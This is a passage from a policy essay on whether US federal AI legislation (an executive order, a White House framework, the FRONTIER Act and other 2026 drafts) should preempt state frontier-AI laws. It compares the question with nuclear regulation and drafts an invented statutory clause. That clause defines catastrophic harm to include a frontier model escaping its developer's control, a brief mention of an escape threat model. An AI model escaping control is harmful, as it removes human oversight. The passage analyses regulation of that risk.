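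In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to enact the administration's framework by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. Congress had not done so by early December, and the proposals had become steadily less favourable to preemption.

| Date | Measure | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits and pressure over funding | Cannot override state laws by itself |
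| March 2026 | White House framework | Would override many AI laws | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Three-year ban on laws about developing models | Sponsors moved its safety rules to a separate bill |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Ban on new duties for developers concerning catastrophic risk | Not enacted; since revised |
| Late 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act draft | Stronger state laws survive | Not enacted |

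The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted by eWeek. Trahan's office expected this to override a California law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, a coalition of safety and consumer groups asked Senate leaders for federal minimum standards that states could exceed (letter published by ARI, 2026).

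By December, Hashim and colleagues were calling the absence of preemption from all three leading bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift may not last. Jay Obernolte, who had championed a uniform national standard, is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, and Jung argues that any preemption will need votes from both parties.

A federal ceiling on state rules did little to limit nuclear regulation. Federal law has long reserved radiation safety for the federal government, yet ALARA grew under that arrangement. In 1983 the Supreme Court also let California keep its moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had given an economic reason for it. A state barred from regulating catastrophic AI risk might similarly present such a rule as consumer protection.

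The downside of a ceiling depends on what the federal law contains. If Congress passes a weak law and cannot agree to improve it, states can't pass stronger ones. Hashim makes this objection to Anthropic's draft, which he thinks could forestall stronger regulation. Salib argued in 2025 that Congress should wait, because a single state law could not create a patchwork and Congress could override later ones if they conflicted. By August 2026, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counted three states with laws requiring safety frameworks. That strengthens the case for uniformity, although the states have largely copied one another.

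### A model clause and an unforeseen harm

An invented clause can combine several of these safeguards:

1. "Covered harm" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a frontier model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack without human oversight or escapes its developer's control.
2. This Act applies only to companies that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year.
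3. The regulator may add a duty only if the duty would substantially reduce the risk of covered harm and its benefits would justify its cost.
4. If a frontier model causes death, injury or damage on the same scale in any other way, the regulator may make these companies report on the cause for up to 12 months. It may not renew this duty.
5. This Act expires after six years.

Suppose hospitals use a frontier model to interpret laboratory results, and an update makes it slightly worse at this. Over five months, 300 patients suffer serious injuries before anyone notices the pattern. Item 1 does not cover this harm because the drafters were thinking about weapons and hackers. The injuries came from many separate mistakes, and did not involve an attack by the model or a loss of human control over it. The regulator cannot order the developer to test future updates on medical data.

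It can use item 4 to find out what happened. If the reports show that the developer skipped such tests, the legislature can add medical errors to the definition. If legislators do nothing, the reporting duty ends after a year. Patients could still sue, and health regulators could still act under their own laws.

With an open definition that included "other serious harms", the regulator could have ordered new tests immediately, but it could also have acted against offensive answers or job losses. Item 4 would not allow the latter, because it relaxes the rule about how a harm must happen but keeps the thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage.

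The clause fails if the model comes from a company that spends $400 million a year. Item 2 would then prevent the regulator from even asking for a report. Drafters could apply item 4 to developers of any size, but small companies would then have to answer to the regulator despite the law's guarantee that it would leave them alone.

### Too rigid, or too easy to repeal?

Safety advocates object that locking a law's scope leaves new dangers uncovered while legislators argue. Salib points out that language models went from being useless curiosities to programming at an elite level in about four years, which is less time than the model clause lasts. California's legislators seem to share the concern. SB 53 says that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

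This objection is more serious when the legislature is slow to act. California turned a report on frontier AI into a law within months, while Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December. Locking a law's scope is therefore riskier at the federal level than in California, and riskiest when the federal law also stops states from acting.

Accelerationists make the opposite complaint that a later legislature can repeal any safeguard. That is true of everything in the model clause, but some safeguards last. The NRC could have repealed the backfit rule through its ordinary procedures, yet the 1988 version survived for more than 35 years, with a well-organised industry defending it. Frontier AI developers are at least as capable of defending a rule that suits them.

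A safeguard can also be useful without being permanent. It can prevent growth that no legislator voted for, such as the growth of ALARA, and force anyone who wants a wider law to argue for it openly. It cannot stop a majority determined to widen the law. Refusing to pass a narrow law wouldn't stop that majority either, since it could write a broad one from scratch.
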